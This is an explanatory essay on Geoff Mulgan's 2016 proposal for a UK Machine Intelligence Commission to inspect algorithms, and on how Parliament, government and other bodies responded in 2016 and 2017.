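# Geoff Mulgan's 2016 proposal for a UK Machine Intelligence Commission

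## Why Mulgan called for a new public body in February 2016

In February 2016, Geoff Mulgan, then chief executive of the British research and innovation foundation Nesta, proposed that the UK create a standing public body called the Machine Intelligence Commission. In a short paper, *A machine intelligence commission for the UK*, he argued that the country needed an institution able to "interrogate, inspect and influence" technology as it developed, and that informed public trust would not grow without one. The paper came out of a talk he gave that month to the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science. Mulgan used "machine intelligence" to cover algorithms, machine learning tools (software that works out its own rules from examples) and uses of big data.

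### What regulators could examine in early 2016

No British regulator was dedicated to algorithms, though several dealt with them in the course of other work. Otjacques (2017) points out in *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* that aviation authorities had long had to approve autopilots. The UK Statistics Authority had an ethics committee for statistical uses of data, and since 2014 the health service had had a National Data Guardian to speak for patients. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforced the Data Protection Act 1998, had the widest reach.

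That Act required organisations to process personal data fairly and lawfully, for specified purposes, and to keep the data accurate, secure and no more extensive than those purposes needed. The regulator held that these rules also applied to the new techniques. *The big data dilemma* (2016), by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, includes the regulator's statement that "Big data is not a game that is played by different rules."

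The Information Commissioner's powers were limited. The Data Protection Act covered only personal data, which the MPs noted is a small proportion of big data. Its principles dealt with how organisations obtained, kept and shared that data, but gave the Commissioner no general brief to examine whether a model built on lawfully held data worked well or should be used for a particular purpose. The Commissioner could audit central government departments and, from February 2015, NHS bodies without their consent, but councils and companies had to agree to an audit. Fines were capped at £500,000. Christopher Graham, the Commissioner at the time, told the MPs that he could not require people to attend an interview and was left "asking them nicely". He also doubted that the offence of obtaining or disclosing personal data without authority would cover someone who identified people in an anonymised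 dataset.

Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society told the same inquiry that regulation always lags behind technology, and wondered whether the UK needed something like an American council on the ethics of big data. The MPs took up the idea in their report, published on 12 February 2016, which recommended that the government establish a Council of Data Ethics within the Alan Turing Institute to deal with the conflicts between privacy, anonymisation, security and public benefit. In a reply that the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published in April, ministers agreed with the proposal for independent oversight and promised to consider how to set up such a council. They were less keen on compulsory audits of local councils, which they thought "may not be required at this stage" because the share of data security incidents that councils accounted for had halved.

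In the same month as Mulgan's talk, MPs called for a related body, a council based at the institute where he spoke. The two proposals differed mainly in function. The council would have given guidance on the ethics of using data, whereas Mulgan wanted a body that could investigate particular systems.

### The argument for an inspecting body

Mulgan started from the observation that new technologies raise moral questions that existing rules do not answer, and that new rules develop around them over time. According to Otjacques's account of the paper, nuclear energy, television and genetically modified organisms had all followed this pattern, and Mulgan saw no reason why decision-making algorithms would be different. He thought neither boundless optimism nor paranoia was a sensible response.

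Hardly anyone can examine a credit-scoring model or a diagnostic program themselves, but people can know that a competent body is examining it and would report a problem. Mulgan called trust based on this knowledge "informed public trust" and held that it requires institutions able to inspect such systems. Without trust, he said, the country would not get the full public and economic benefits of the technology. He thought strict rules allow a lasting market to form, even though they may look like a handicap to a firm that enters early.

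The trade body techUK warned MPs later in 2016 that over-regulation at this stage could stall or stifle innovation. This objection is weaker against Mulgan's proposal than against a licensing regime, because he did not ask for powers to approve or forbid products.

Mulgan called for a new body, although regulators and ethics committees already existed, because "it's currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done". MPs quoted that line in October in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). They had found plenty of activity, including an ethics board at the AI company Google DeepMind, an engineers' initiative on the design of autonomous systems and an inquiry in the European Parliament, but they could not tell whether any of these groups were learning from the others. This is probably the best-supported step in the argument.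 It does not depend on any theory of public trust, because there is a gap if the data protection regulator's remit ends at personal data and no other body covers the rest.

Mulgan did not expect much from the alternative of making companies and departments disclose how their systems work and letting the public judge. Some of Nesta's own work supported disclosure. Harry Armstrong suggested in a 2015 report, which the MPs cited, that opaque reasoning breeds mistrust when the stakes are high. In Otjacques's rendering, Mulgan's reason was that transparency is hard to use without technical skills that were still scarce. Somebody has to read the code, test the data and understand the business around them. Experience with much simpler disclosures supports him, since privacy notices are written in ordinary words and the Information Commissioner still had to advise companies to keep theirs shorter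 than a short Shakespeare play. On this view, disclosure is useful mostly to an expert intermediary, and the commission was meant partly to serve as one.

### The precedents

Mulgan cited human fertilisation, biotech and energy as fields that showed how trust can be earned. He said a lack of trust had held back progress in GM crops and the use of personal health data.

Fertilisation is the clearest of the successes. In 1982 the government set up a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. In *Moral Thinking and Government Policy*, Warnock traced its origin to "growing public concern" about new infertility treatments and related research. The committee considered what policies and safeguards should apply, including their social, ethical and legal implications, and a permanent regulator followed. Public concern thus preceded the institution, consistent with Mulgan's account.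 Biotech and energy are less specific categories. The biotech success was presumably medical, since GM crops, also a product of biotechnology, appear among the failures. Energy most likely means nuclear power, which Mulgan lists among the technologies that acquired their own rules.

GM crops are plants whose genes scientists have altered directly, for instance to make them resist a pest or a weedkiller. British shoppers and campaigners turned against them in the late 1990s, supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own products, and no UK farmer was growing a GM crop commercially at the time of Mulgan's talk. The dispute also produced a precedent for Mulgan's proposal, seventeen years earlier. In *How we can engineer an independent genetics body*, Warnock (1999) argued for a standing Royal Commission on genetic engineering in people, animals and plants, modelled on her own earlier inquiry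 and with hearings that could be open to the public.

The health data case was recent and, for his audience, probably the more painful. In 2013 NHS England and the Health and Social Care Information Centre introduced care.data, a programme to extract and link patients' records for use in planning and research. Consultants estimated in 2014 that better use of data analytics could save the NHS between £16 billion and £66 billion a year. Family doctors, who would have had to hand over the records, protested loudly, and the programme stopped before it had properly started. Ministers appointed Dame Fiona Caldicott as National Data Guardian in 2014 as part of an effort to regain patients' trust. The programme was due to relaunch in September 2015 but was paused again while she worked on how patients could opt out, and the government closed it in July 2016.

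### Does oversight produce trust?

The precedents show that trust and oversight occur together, but not that one causes the other. The roboticist Alan Winfield told MPs that people trust airlines because they belong to "a highly regulated industry with an excellent safety record", which gives two possible causes. If the trust comes mainly from the safety record, a regulator earns trust only to the extent that it makes flying safer, and a body that inspects without improving anything would earn little. Fertility treatment is similarly ambiguous, because it had a respected regulator and also produced a great many healthy children.

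The failures pose another problem for Mulgan's argument. He cites genetically modified organisms both as a technology that acquired its own rules and as one that the public rejected, so rules alone cannot have been enough to win public acceptance. Care.data did not recover after it got a watchdog, although a defender could fairly reply that the watchdog came too late.

Witnesses to the two parliamentary inquiries also gave a different explanation. Nick Jennings, a computer scientist, said that those behind GM plants had not engaged the public early or quickly enough. John Williams of the Royal College of Physicians contrasted care.data with a similar scheme in Scotland, which he said had succeeded because its organisers built the process with patients. Neither man blamed the lack of an inspector. A standing body could run public consultations as well as investigations, but if engagement is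 what builds trust, strong investigative powers need some other justification.

Distrust may also not always do as much harm as Mulgan feared. A 2015 poll considered by members of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee found that 79% of UK adults were concerned about their privacy online, yet people kept using online services in enormous numbers. Distrust seems to do the most harm when a programme depends on professionals' cooperation or ministers' resolve, as care.data did. That would make Mulgan's argument stronger for public services than for consumer technology.

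A deeper objection is that trust may be the wrong target. Trusting a system that does not deserve it is harmful, and a body judged by public confidence has a motive to reassure. The MPs who wrote about big data called distrust over privacy and security "often well founded", which implies that the remedy is to change the practices. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI*, based on a 2025 survey of 3,727 adults, likewise treats improving public attitudes and building systems worthy of trust as separate tasks. Mulgan's word "informed" partly answers this objection. Informed trust ought to fall when the inspector finds a fault, so a good commission would sometimes make people trust a product less. Its success would then depend on whether confidence rose and fell with the quality of the systems, and rising trust alone would not count in its favour.

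### The December 2025 survey

Nesta returned to the subject nearly ten years later. The polling company Opinium questioned 2,050 UK adults between 19 and 21 November 2025, and weighted the answers to match the national population, according to Peach and Berditchevskaia, who work at Nesta's Centre for Collective Intelligence Design. The results came out in December. Nesta led with the finding that 40% of the public trust the public sector to use AI responsibly. Horton (2025), in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*, gives the other main figures:

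| Question | Answers |
| --- | --- |
| AI in the public sector overall | 41% dangerous and should not be used; 29% should be widely adopted |
| Most comfortable with AI in | NHS 38%; transport 37%; education 36% |
| Least comfortable with AI in | policing 28%; defence 28%; social care 29% |
| What should matter more in deciding on its use | public support 46%; saving money 18% |
| Who should have a say beforehand | 52% consult the public; about 20% leave it to experts |

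With a sample of this size, chance alone would move a figure by about two percentage points either way, but wording matters much more. In *Giving the public a seat at the table on AI decision*, Kathy Peach, who directs the Nesta centre, described the 41% as people who see such uses as "dangerous or unproven". That view is milder than wanting AI kept out altogether, since someone who thinks a tool unproven might accept it after a good trial. When DSIT, the government's science department, asked in its 2025/2026 survey about the public sector using data to uncover patterns and trends, 75% of adults said they were comfortable.

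The poll is decent evidence that many people in the UK lacked confidence in public-sector AI in late 2025, which fits Mulgan's premise that such technologies raise public worries. It cannot establish his claim about how to address those worries, because it was taken only once, had no comparison group living under an inspecting body, and recorded answers that also reflect general feelings about government. It also doesn't show whether the 40% or the remaining respondents had the better judgement. The preference for consulting the public over leaving matters to experts is, if anything, slightly at odds with a proposal built around expert inspection.

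Nesta's workshops come closer to testing Mulgan's claim. Nesta's *Public AI assurance* describes 36 sessions in 2025 in which 281 members of the public and social care users assessed two tools, one for analysing responses to government consultations and one for taking social workers' notes. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Social Readiness* reports that participants' trust in the public sector to deploy AI responsibly rose by 11% after the deliberation on the consultation tool. Because this is a change in the same people, it is better evidence of cause than the poll. But the participants had examined a tool themselves, with time and teaching materials, whereas Mulgan's claim was about the millions who never will and would know only that somebody else had. Testing that claim would take an experiment in which researchers told some respondents, chosen at random, that an independent inspector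 had examined a system, and varied what the inspector had found.

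## What the commission would have done and what powers it would have had

### Remit, tasks and staff

According to Mulgan's summary, the commission would have helped machine intelligence to develop while "ensuring that the public interest is protected". Its remit would have covered the technology across sectors, so staff could have looked at both a bank's lending model and a council's fraud-detection software. Unlike the Information Commissioner's remit, it would not have been limited to personal data.

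It is risky to give one body the job of both promoting a technology and protecting the public from it. The United States broke up its Atomic Energy Commission in 1975, largely because critics thought that an agency promoting nuclear power could not also regulate it. Mulgan's commission would have run less of this risk than a licensing agency, since it would not have issued approvals that firms could lobby for. But it might still have been slow to publish bad news about an industry it was supposed to help.

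Mulgan's phrase "interrogate, inspect and influence" suggests that staff running an inquiry might have asked an organisation what its system was for and how it used the results, examined the system and its data, and then recommended changes to the operator, a regulator or ministers.

The work called for an unusual mix of people, because programmers alone would miss many of the problems. Otjacques reports that Mulgan wanted strong capabilities in law, social science and design, alongside technical knowledge of data, information architectures (the way an organisation's databases and systems fit together) and business models. Otjacques notes that the way people collect, clean and check the data can matter as much as the learning technique, and that a system that works as its designers intended may still do harm because of how its owner makes money.

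Recruiting such people would have been hard. Andrews, in *Algorithms, regulation and governance readiness*, cites a forecast of a significant shortage of data scientists in Europe by 2020, and argues that large technology companies already hold far more information and resources than the governments trying to oversee them. A small public body would have had to compete with those companies for staff.

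Nesta's summary and Otjacques's account both give informed public trust as the aim of public engagement, but neither gives a method, such as open hearings or citizens' panels. They also give no budget, no number of members, and no rule about who would appoint and dismiss them. Both leave open whether the commission would have been a statutory body, with its existence and powers fixed by an Act of Parliament. These are serious gaps because the commission would sometimes have had to criticise government departments, and a body that depends on ministers for its money and survival has reason to be careful about doing so.

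### Powers to investigate but not to approve

The proposal was more definite about the commission's powers. According to Otjacques, Mulgan wanted it to have "strong powers of investigation and of recommendation" but no authority to approve or certify products. It could have found out how a system worked and told the public, but it could not have ordered anyone to withdraw a product.

It is unclear whether "strong" meant a legal right to demand documents, code and interviews, with a penalty for refusal, or only a broad licence to ask. *Foundations for the Future* (2021) sketches several kinds of institution for governing AI, including an investigator that relies on the goodwill of the organisation under investigation. That model would have suited Mulgan's purpose badly, because the firms with the most to hide would be the most likely to refuse, and they could cite trade secrets. The Information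 Commissioner had already complained of having to ask people nicely for interviews. The commission needed powers of compulsion to be more than a research institute.

Mulgan also accepted that the commission's role would very likely change over time, and the wording of the proposal did change. Around the end of 2017, he described it on a Nesta page as guiding "behaviours, understanding, norms and rules", with "some formal powers of investigation and action". "Action" goes further than recommendation, and "formal" may imply a basis in law. But "some" is weaker than "strong", and the phrase comes from a single sentence in a survey of all Nesta's work on AI.

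The two descriptions are compatible, because a body can have the power to order an organisation to hand over records, or to suspend a system that is causing harm, without approving any system in advance. The change seems to have strengthened the commission's powers slightly at most, and it did not turn the commission into a licensing body. On the same page Mulgan wrote that standards would be needed in time, that none yet existed, and that Nesta was working with the British Standards Institution on where they might help. Another organisation could have handled certification against such standards.

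### The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution

In October 2016, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee compared the powers of Mulgan's proposed commission to those of the "now disbanded" Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution. The government created that commission in 1970 as a standing group of part-time experts to advise the Queen, ministers, Parliament and the public. The prime minister recommended its members, who came from a range of disciplines and had the support of a small secretariat. They mostly chose their own subjects, spent a year or two on each taking evidence and visiting sites, and published a report to which ministers were expected to reply.

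Its royal warrant entitled it to call for witnesses and documents. But a royal commission could not punish anyone who refused unless Parliament had passed a law allowing it, so in practice it relied on its standing to get cooperation. It could not license a factory, fine a polluter or set a limit on emissions.

Its influence was nevertheless considerable, though uneven. In 1983 it recommended a move to unleaded petrol, and ministers accepted the principle on the day of publication, although a vigorous public campaign against lead was already under way and the report was not solely responsible. In 2000 it called for a 60% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, which the government adopted as a goal three years later. Ministers took eleven years to act on its 1976 proposal for a single pollution inspectorate, which they created in 1987. The record suggests that a body with no sanctions can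 change national policy if its work is good and ministers are receptive, but that it cannot control the timing. Such delays are a bigger handicap with software, which a company can replace several times in eleven years.

Its 1989 report on the release of genetically engineered organisms bears directly on Mulgan's argument. The report recommended legal controls, and Parliament enacted a system of consents the following year. British shoppers still rejected GM food less than a decade later, so an early expert inquiry whose advice became law did not secure public trust.

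The missing details about the proposed commission's legal basis matter because ministers can more easily abolish a body that was not created by an Act of Parliament. In July 2010 the new coalition government announced plans to abolish both the Royal Commission, as part of a cull of public agencies, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which regulates fertility clinics. No Act had created the Royal Commission, so ministers did not need one to end it, and it closed in March 2011. The Authority was statutory, so ministers had to obtain legal powers and consult. They met strong opposition and dropped the plan in January 2013.

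### Licensing before use

The fertility regulator also provides the clearest contrast with the powers Mulgan proposed. Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, a clinic needs a licence from the Authority to create embryos outside the body, and doing so without one is a crime. The Authority inspects clinics, attaches conditions to their licences and can suspend or revoke them. Mulgan counted human fertilisation among the fields that had shown how trust can be earned, but his proposal did not include licensing, the power that most distinguishes that field's regulator. If licensing reassures patients, the precedent supports a stronger body than the one he proposed.

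Mulgan's caution is easier to defend on grounds of timing. The first baby conceived by IVF was born in 1978, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority began licensing in 1991. By then doctors and lawmakers knew what the procedure involved and which acts they wanted to control. Machine intelligence in 2016 was a loose group of techniques with thousands of uses, and it was unclear what a licence would cover.

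In March 2016, a month after Mulgan's talk, the lawyer Andrew Tutt (2016) took the opposite view in *An FDA for Algorithms*. He called for a federal agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether medicines may go on sale. The agency could have sorted algorithms into classes by their design, complexity and potential for harm. Developers of algorithms in certain classes would have had to prove in trials that their products were safe and effective before selling them. The agency could also have required disclosure and restricted how people used a product.

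Tutt was concerned with software whose failure could do serious damage, such as that used in self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and power grids. He argued that the courts would cope badly with such failures. As Otjacques explains, Tutt worried that nobody can reliably predict when a learning system will fail or explain afterwards why it did, so a court would struggle to decide whether the algorithm had fallen below a legal standard, or how to divide the blame among the people who wrote it, sold it and used it. A check before sale avoids some of that difficulty because the developer has to produce the evidence while there is still time to act on it.

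AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) adds two arguments for requiring approval before sale. The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski points out that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Also, a firm that cannot sell without approval has a strong motive to obey the law, whereas rich technology companies can treat fines as a "budget line". Both arguments count against Mulgan's design, since a company that is not deterred by fines would find it even easier to ignore a critical report.

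Approval has its own weaknesses. The AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* warns of "check-box certification", in which firms satisfy a form and regulators neglect the enforcement powers they already have, and of capture by the industry. A medicine is also a fixed molecule that doctors give for named conditions, whereas a developer can alter software every week and a customer can put it to a use that nobody tested. Each alteration would raise the question of whether the old approval still held.

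The main objection to early licensing is that it would fix the rules before anyone understood the technology. Rob Buckingham, who worked on robotics at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, made a version of this argument to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee when discussing driverless cars. He wanted open testing first, with regulation to follow "when we have more information about what the issues are". But Kapczynski's point about drugs implies that the information may never arrive unless a regulator demands it. Mulgan's commission might have resolved this disagreement by gathering the information without holding up sales, but only if it had the power to compel answers.

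On balance, Tutt has the better case for the narrow group of products that could kill someone if they failed and whose success a trial can measure, such as a program that reads scans. Mulgan's approach suits the much larger group of other products, for which people do not yet agree on what a good result would be.

Other designs of the period fell between the two. Fitsilis (2020), in *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms*, describes a plan by the legal scholar Matthew Scherer for an American agency with separate policy and certification arms. In Scherer's own version, uncertified products would have stayed legal, but their makers would have faced much stricter liability for any harm. In 2017 the European Parliament asked for an agency to monitor robotics and AI across sectors, identify good practice and recommend rules to public authorities, which is close to what Mulgan wanted. Fitsilis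 objects to the Parliament's proposal because a new agency would be costly, probably inefficient, and likely to overlap with existing ones.

### Can people ignore a body without sanctions?

Aviation offers some reassurance. Philip Nelson, who ran the research council that funds British engineering, told the Science and Technology Committee in May 2016 that the investigation after any accident, as well as regulation, helps give the public confidence in flying. In Britain, separate bodies investigate and regulate. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch can compel evidence but cannot ground an aircraft. It sends safety recommendations to those who can act on them, including the regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, and they must reply.

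An investigator does not need its own sanctions if it can get the facts and someone else has both the power to act and a duty to respond. Mulgan's commission would have had such a partner where a strong regulator already existed, as in finance or medicines. In unregulated areas, which were a large part of the reason for proposing it, there would often have been no regulator to act on its recommendations. Publicity might have been enough to move a hospital or a high-street bank, but it would have had less effect on a data broker that the public has never heard of.

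### A one-off inquiry instead

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and two allied organisations suggested a temporary "Warnock-Style" inquiry in their evidence to the same MPs. The name referred to Mary Warnock's committee on fertility treatment, which sat for two years and reported in 1984. The committee recommended a statutory licensing authority and a 14-day limit on research using human embryos, and Parliament put both into law in 1990.

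Such an inquiry is cheap, can attract eminent people who would never take a permanent post, and has no incentive to prolong its existence. It is also good at settling moral questions that divide the public but need an answer in law. The 14-day limit was a compromise that scientists could work with and inspectors could check.

The weakness of a one-off inquiry is that it ends once it has reported. Warnock's committee dealt with one field of medicine, and even there the law took six years to follow. An inquiry into machine intelligence that reported in 2018 would have described systems that companies had largely replaced by 2024. It would also have had no staff to examine a particular system when something went wrong. Warnock seems to have seen the limits of an inquiry, since by 1999 she was asking for a standing body on genetics. An inquiry could also settle the principles and a permanent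 body could then apply them, as happened with fertility treatment.

### An illustration: DeepMind and the Royal Free

A case that became public two months after Mulgan's talk illustrates the commission's proposed remit, though he did not use it himself. In September 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, agreed to share patient records with the AI company Google DeepMind, which was building an app called Streams to alert doctors to acute kidney injury. The records covered about 1.6 million people and went back five years. Journalists reported the scale of the transfer in spring 2016. The app used a standard NHS formula, not machine learning, but the deal would have fallen within that remit as a use of big data.

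The Information Commissioner investigated and ruled in July 2017 that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act. It had not told patients properly what would happen to their records, and it had handed over more of them than testing the app justified. The Commissioner did not fine the trust, which signed an undertaking to establish a proper legal basis for the work, assess the effect on privacy and commission an independent audit. The ruling was against the trust and not DeepMind, because the Act placed its duties on the organisation that controlled the data.

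Mulgan's commission could have asked questions outside the scope of data protection law, such as whether the app helped patients, what DeepMind stood to gain, whether the trust had got a good deal, and whether other hospitals were about to sign similar agreements. It could have questioned DeepMind as well as the trust, and it might have begun looking into the agreement before a journalist did. National advice would have been useful, since two years later MPs found in UK Parliament's *Algorithms in decision-making* that public bodies were still making such deals "without the benefit of comprehensive national guidance".

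The commission could not have blocked the transfer, ordered DeepMind to delete the records or fined anyone. Without a legal right to documents, it might not even have seen the contract. In 2016 DeepMind invited a panel of outside reviewers to scrutinise its health work, but the company could disband the panel whenever it chose, and the panel ended after Google took over that part of the business.

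The Commissioner had sanctions but chose not to use the heaviest of them. Instead, the trust signed a list of improvements much like one Mulgan's commission might have recommended. But it signed knowing that the Commissioner could have issued an enforcement notice or a fine. The commission would have had to get the same agreement by persuasion, or by passing its findings to the Commissioner.

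## How Parliament and government responded in 2016 and 2017

Mulgan's proposal reached Parliament through the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs who examine the government's science policy. The MPs had asked ministers for a short statement of the evidence behind their AI policy, and ministers could not produce one. The MPs therefore opened an inquiry into robotics and AI in March 2016, a month after Mulgan's talk. They received 67 written submissions, questioned 12 witnesses, visited Google DeepMind in London and published their report on 12 October.

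### The evidence on regulation

Witnesses broadly agreed that the ethical and legal questions needed attention straight away. They disagreed about how soon binding rules should follow.

Some of the demand for rules came from people who would have to follow them. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, reported a "genuine request from researchers and industries" for a legal and ethical framework that they could plan around. Mike Wilson of the robot maker ABB Robotics said that standards and laws were not keeping up with the technology. Philip Nelson, the research council head who had pointed to air accident investigation, thought AI would probably eventually need something like the Civil Aviation Authority as well. The Authority licenses airlines and can ground aircraft, so a similar body for AI would have been much stronger than Mulgan's commission, but Nelson expected it to be needed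 only as the technology developed.

Rob Buckingham and techUK warned against regulating too early, which techUK thought could lose the UK its lead. But techUK also told the MPs that governance frameworks were "vital" because the country needed a way to discuss the ethics of AI. It objected to early, binding rules, so the part of Mulgan's plan most likely to trouble it was any legal right to demand a company's source code.

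The MPs also heard evidence that inspection would be hard. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. One of its moves was so odd that commentators assumed it had malfunctioned, and nobody could fully explain the move. Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher, said his field had treated interpreting its algorithms as secondary to performance. An inspector with complete access to such a system might still have been unable to say why it reached a particular decision.

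But inspectors can find many faults without that kind of explanation. The MPs described how Google's photo app had labelled pictures of black people as gorillas. Anyone who tested the app on a wide enough range of faces could have found the fault. Ansgar Koene and Yohko Hatada of the University of Nottingham told the inquiry that the choice of training data can introduce such bias, and an investigator could have asked to see that data.

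### What the MPs took up and what they left out

The MPs cited Mulgan's paper in two adjacent paragraphs. One cited his line that it was no one's job. The other covered the proposed commission in a single sentence, which included the comparison to the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution. The MPs did not discuss whether the commission was a good idea.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee concluded that it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations", but that careful scrutiny of AI's ethical, legal and social effects had to begin at once. It recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute.

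| Feature | Machine Intelligence Commission | Commission on Artificial Intelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Home | A new public institution | The Alan Turing Institute |
| Scope | Algorithms, machine learning and uses of big data | AI, in coordination with a separate Council of Data Ethics |
| People | Staff with skills in law, social science, design, data and business models | Members from law, social science, philosophy, the sciences, mathematics, engineering, industry, NGOs and the public |
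| Tasks | Inspect systems, recommend changes, engage the public | Set principles, advise ministers on regulation, run public dialogue |
| Powers | Strong powers of investigation, none of approval | None specified |

The MPs accepted Mulgan's diagnosis and agreed that the body should be permanent and draw on several disciplines. They left out inspection, the most distinctive part of his proposal, and gave no reason. They may have thought investigative powers were too close to the early regulation they had just rejected.

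The omission fits badly with their findings, which listed verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety as issues that "require ongoing monitoring". A committee that writes principles cannot tell whether anyone follows them unless it or somebody else can inspect the systems in use.

Five universities and a research council had founded the Turing Institute in 2015, so as host it could supply experts that a small public body would have struggled to recruit. But it also had research partnerships with organisations such as Intel and the intelligence agency GCHQ. Those ties would have been awkward for an inspector, who might have had to investigate the institute's partners, though they matter little to a group drafting general principles.

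The MPs also divided the work between two bodies, because they still wanted the Council of Data Ethics that they had recommended in February. Many cases would have concerned both bodies, since a machine learning system depends on its data as much as on its algorithm. For example, DeepMind's work with NHS hospitals raised questions about patients' consent, which suited the council, and about the use of AI in diagnosis, which suited the Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Mulgan's proposal for a single body would have avoided this overlap.

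On public involvement, the MPs were more specific than Mulgan. The Involve Foundation, a charity that promotes public participation, told them that policy should not rest on a narrow range of experts. Officials had recently drawn on such a range in March 2016, when they invited policymakers, academics and industry leaders to a workshop entitled "RAS Policy and the Public" (RAS stands for robotics and autonomous systems). In response, the MPs proposed reserving places for members of the public on the Commission on Artificial Intelligence itself.

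### The Turing Institute's offer and the government's reply

When the Committee published its report, Google, Amazon and other companies had just formed the Partnership on AI, an industry group to study the technology's risks and benefits. Tania Mathias, the Committee's interim chair, told ministers that the group's formation "does not absolve the government of its responsibilities", Trusted Reviews reported. The industry body techUK's *UK must take leadership in AI development and implementation* (2016) called the MPs' report a step in the right direction.

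The Royal Society (2016), the UK's national academy of sciences, announced the same day that it was already reviewing the governance of data and machine learning with the British Academy, its counterpart for the humanities and social sciences. It hoped the results would be useful to government, and the ongoing review gave ministers a reason to wait.

The Alan Turing Institute (2016) wrote to the MPs on 21 October. Its chief executive, Alan Wilson, said that if the recommendation went ahead, the institute would "very much welcome the opportunity to lead the creation of the Commission". Stephen Metcalfe, by then the Committee's chair, replied that he was pleased the institute was ready. Wilson's offer was conditional, and he had made it to MPs who had no power to set the body up, but Tech Monitor reported the exchange as a big step forward in which the institute had agreed to work with the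 government.

The prime minister, Theresa May, showed little sign of interest in the idea. On 30 November 2016, she replied to her science advisers about a separate report on robotics and AI (10 Downing Street, 2016). She mentioned the MPs' report in passing, summarising it as a case for more coordination through a government strategy and for better science and technology skills. She did not mention the proposed ethics body.

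The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published the government's formal response on 16 January 2017. According to UK Parliament's *Algorithms in decision-making* (2018), ministers answered the recommendation for a Commission on Artificial Intelligence by saying that the Royal Society and the British Academy were already working on the matter. Ministers did not set up the commission, and nothing came of the Turing Institute's offer.

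The leaders of the academies' review, Ottoline Leyser for the Royal Society (2017) and Genevra Richardson for the British Academy (2017), jointly welcomed the response as a "signal" that government would draw on expertise to find the best principles and the soundest regulation. They added that analysing huge amounts of sensitive data carried risks that needed safeguards.

Ministers could reasonably wait a few months for an expert review, but this one was a poor substitute for what the MPs had asked for. It covered the management and use of data, and the MPs later complained that the finished report "did not tackle algorithms more generally". The other proposed body, a Council of Data Ethics, was no closer to being set up. In April 2017, a year after ministers had promised to consider how to establish it, the Royal Statistical Society was still arguing in *RSS evidence on the use of algorithms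 in decision making* (2017) that such a council would be helpful.

That evidence went to a new inquiry, which the MPs had opened in February after Stephanie Mathisen of the campaign group Sense about Science suggested the subject. The inquiry stopped when May called a general election for 8 June, and a new committee revived it afterwards. The interruption probably slowed the idea's progress in Parliament.

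### Similar proposals in 2017

Two days before the election, Mulgan restated his case in a public lecture at Jesus College, Cambridge. According to a summary by the university's Centre for Science and Policy, *Dr S T Lee Public Policy Lecture 2017* (2017), he argued that AI could learn from other fields, and that new kinds of "machine intelligence commission" could combine a better understanding of where the technology was heading with efforts to reduce risks and engage the public. The summary does not mention investigative powers, but Mulgan had probably not dropped them from his proposal, since he wrote about them again around the end of the year.

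His warning had become stronger. In 2016 he had said that a lack of trust would limit the technology's benefits, and now he predicted that without such institutions, crises and scandals would become a major barrier to progress. A scandal followed in March 2018, when journalists revealed how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to target political messages. MPs called it a test case that strengthened the argument for effective data protection. The scandal did not visibly hold back AI in Britain, where the government announced a deal with the AI industry worth almost £1 billion in April 2018.

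The Conservative Party had meanwhile promised, in its May 2017 manifesto, to create an expert Data Use and Ethics Commission to advise regulators and Parliament on how organisations use data and how to prevent abuse. The manifesto does not credit Mulgan, and its wording is closer to the Council of Data Ethics. Like his proposal, it describes a body that would report to Parliament as well as to government, which would make it harder for ministers to ignore. The promise did not include powers to investigate. The Conservatives lost their majority at the election but stayed in office.

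The academies published their report at the end of June. The Royal Society's *New governance needed for data use in 21st century* (2017) says the existing framework for governing data could not keep pace with technology, and calls for a new, independent body to oversee the whole framework and safeguard public confidence. The law firm Bristows' *Data Management and Use* (2017) lists the functions the academies thought good governance required: anticipating and monitoring change, building good practice and setting standards, and enforcing rules and providing remedies. The academies expected the new body mainly to recommend action to others, and to fill gaps itself only where no existing organisation could.

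The stewardship body proposed in the British Academy's *Data management and use* was the closest of the year's proposals to Mulgan's, although there is no clear evidence that the academies took the idea from him. *Data management and use* gives the body the task of "expert investigation into novel questions and issues". Mulgan's staff could have examined individual systems, such as a particular bank's lending model, whereas the academies' body would more likely have asked whether any regulator was responsible for lending models in general. It would have dealt with his complaint that the job belonged to no one, but left the inspection to others.

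Industry did not object to the academies' report, which techUK called "important and timely" in a comment on WiredGov. techUK had warned the MPs about over-regulation the year before. Its response supports the view that technology companies would have accepted a new public body as long as it could not issue binding rules.

Direct criticism of Mulgan's paper is hard to find. The MPs described his commission without assessing it, and those who opposed regulation argued against rules he had not proposed. The most serious counter-argument came from a Royal Society report on machine learning, published in April 2017, which discussed AI regulation in general. According to the House of Lords committee report *AI in the UK* (2018), the Royal Society favoured regulating AI sector by sector over a single approach for the whole economy.

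The case for the sectoral approach is that a program that reads X-rays and one that prices car insurance can do very different kinds of harm, which medical and financial regulators already understand. But some uses of AI, such as sifting job applications, have no specialist regulator. A cross-sector investigator could have covered those gaps and left rule-making to the regulators, so the Royal Society's argument counts more against a single AI regulator than against Mulgan's commission. Mulgan would still have had to show how his staff could match the medical regulator's knowledge of medicine, though nobody challenged him on this in print.

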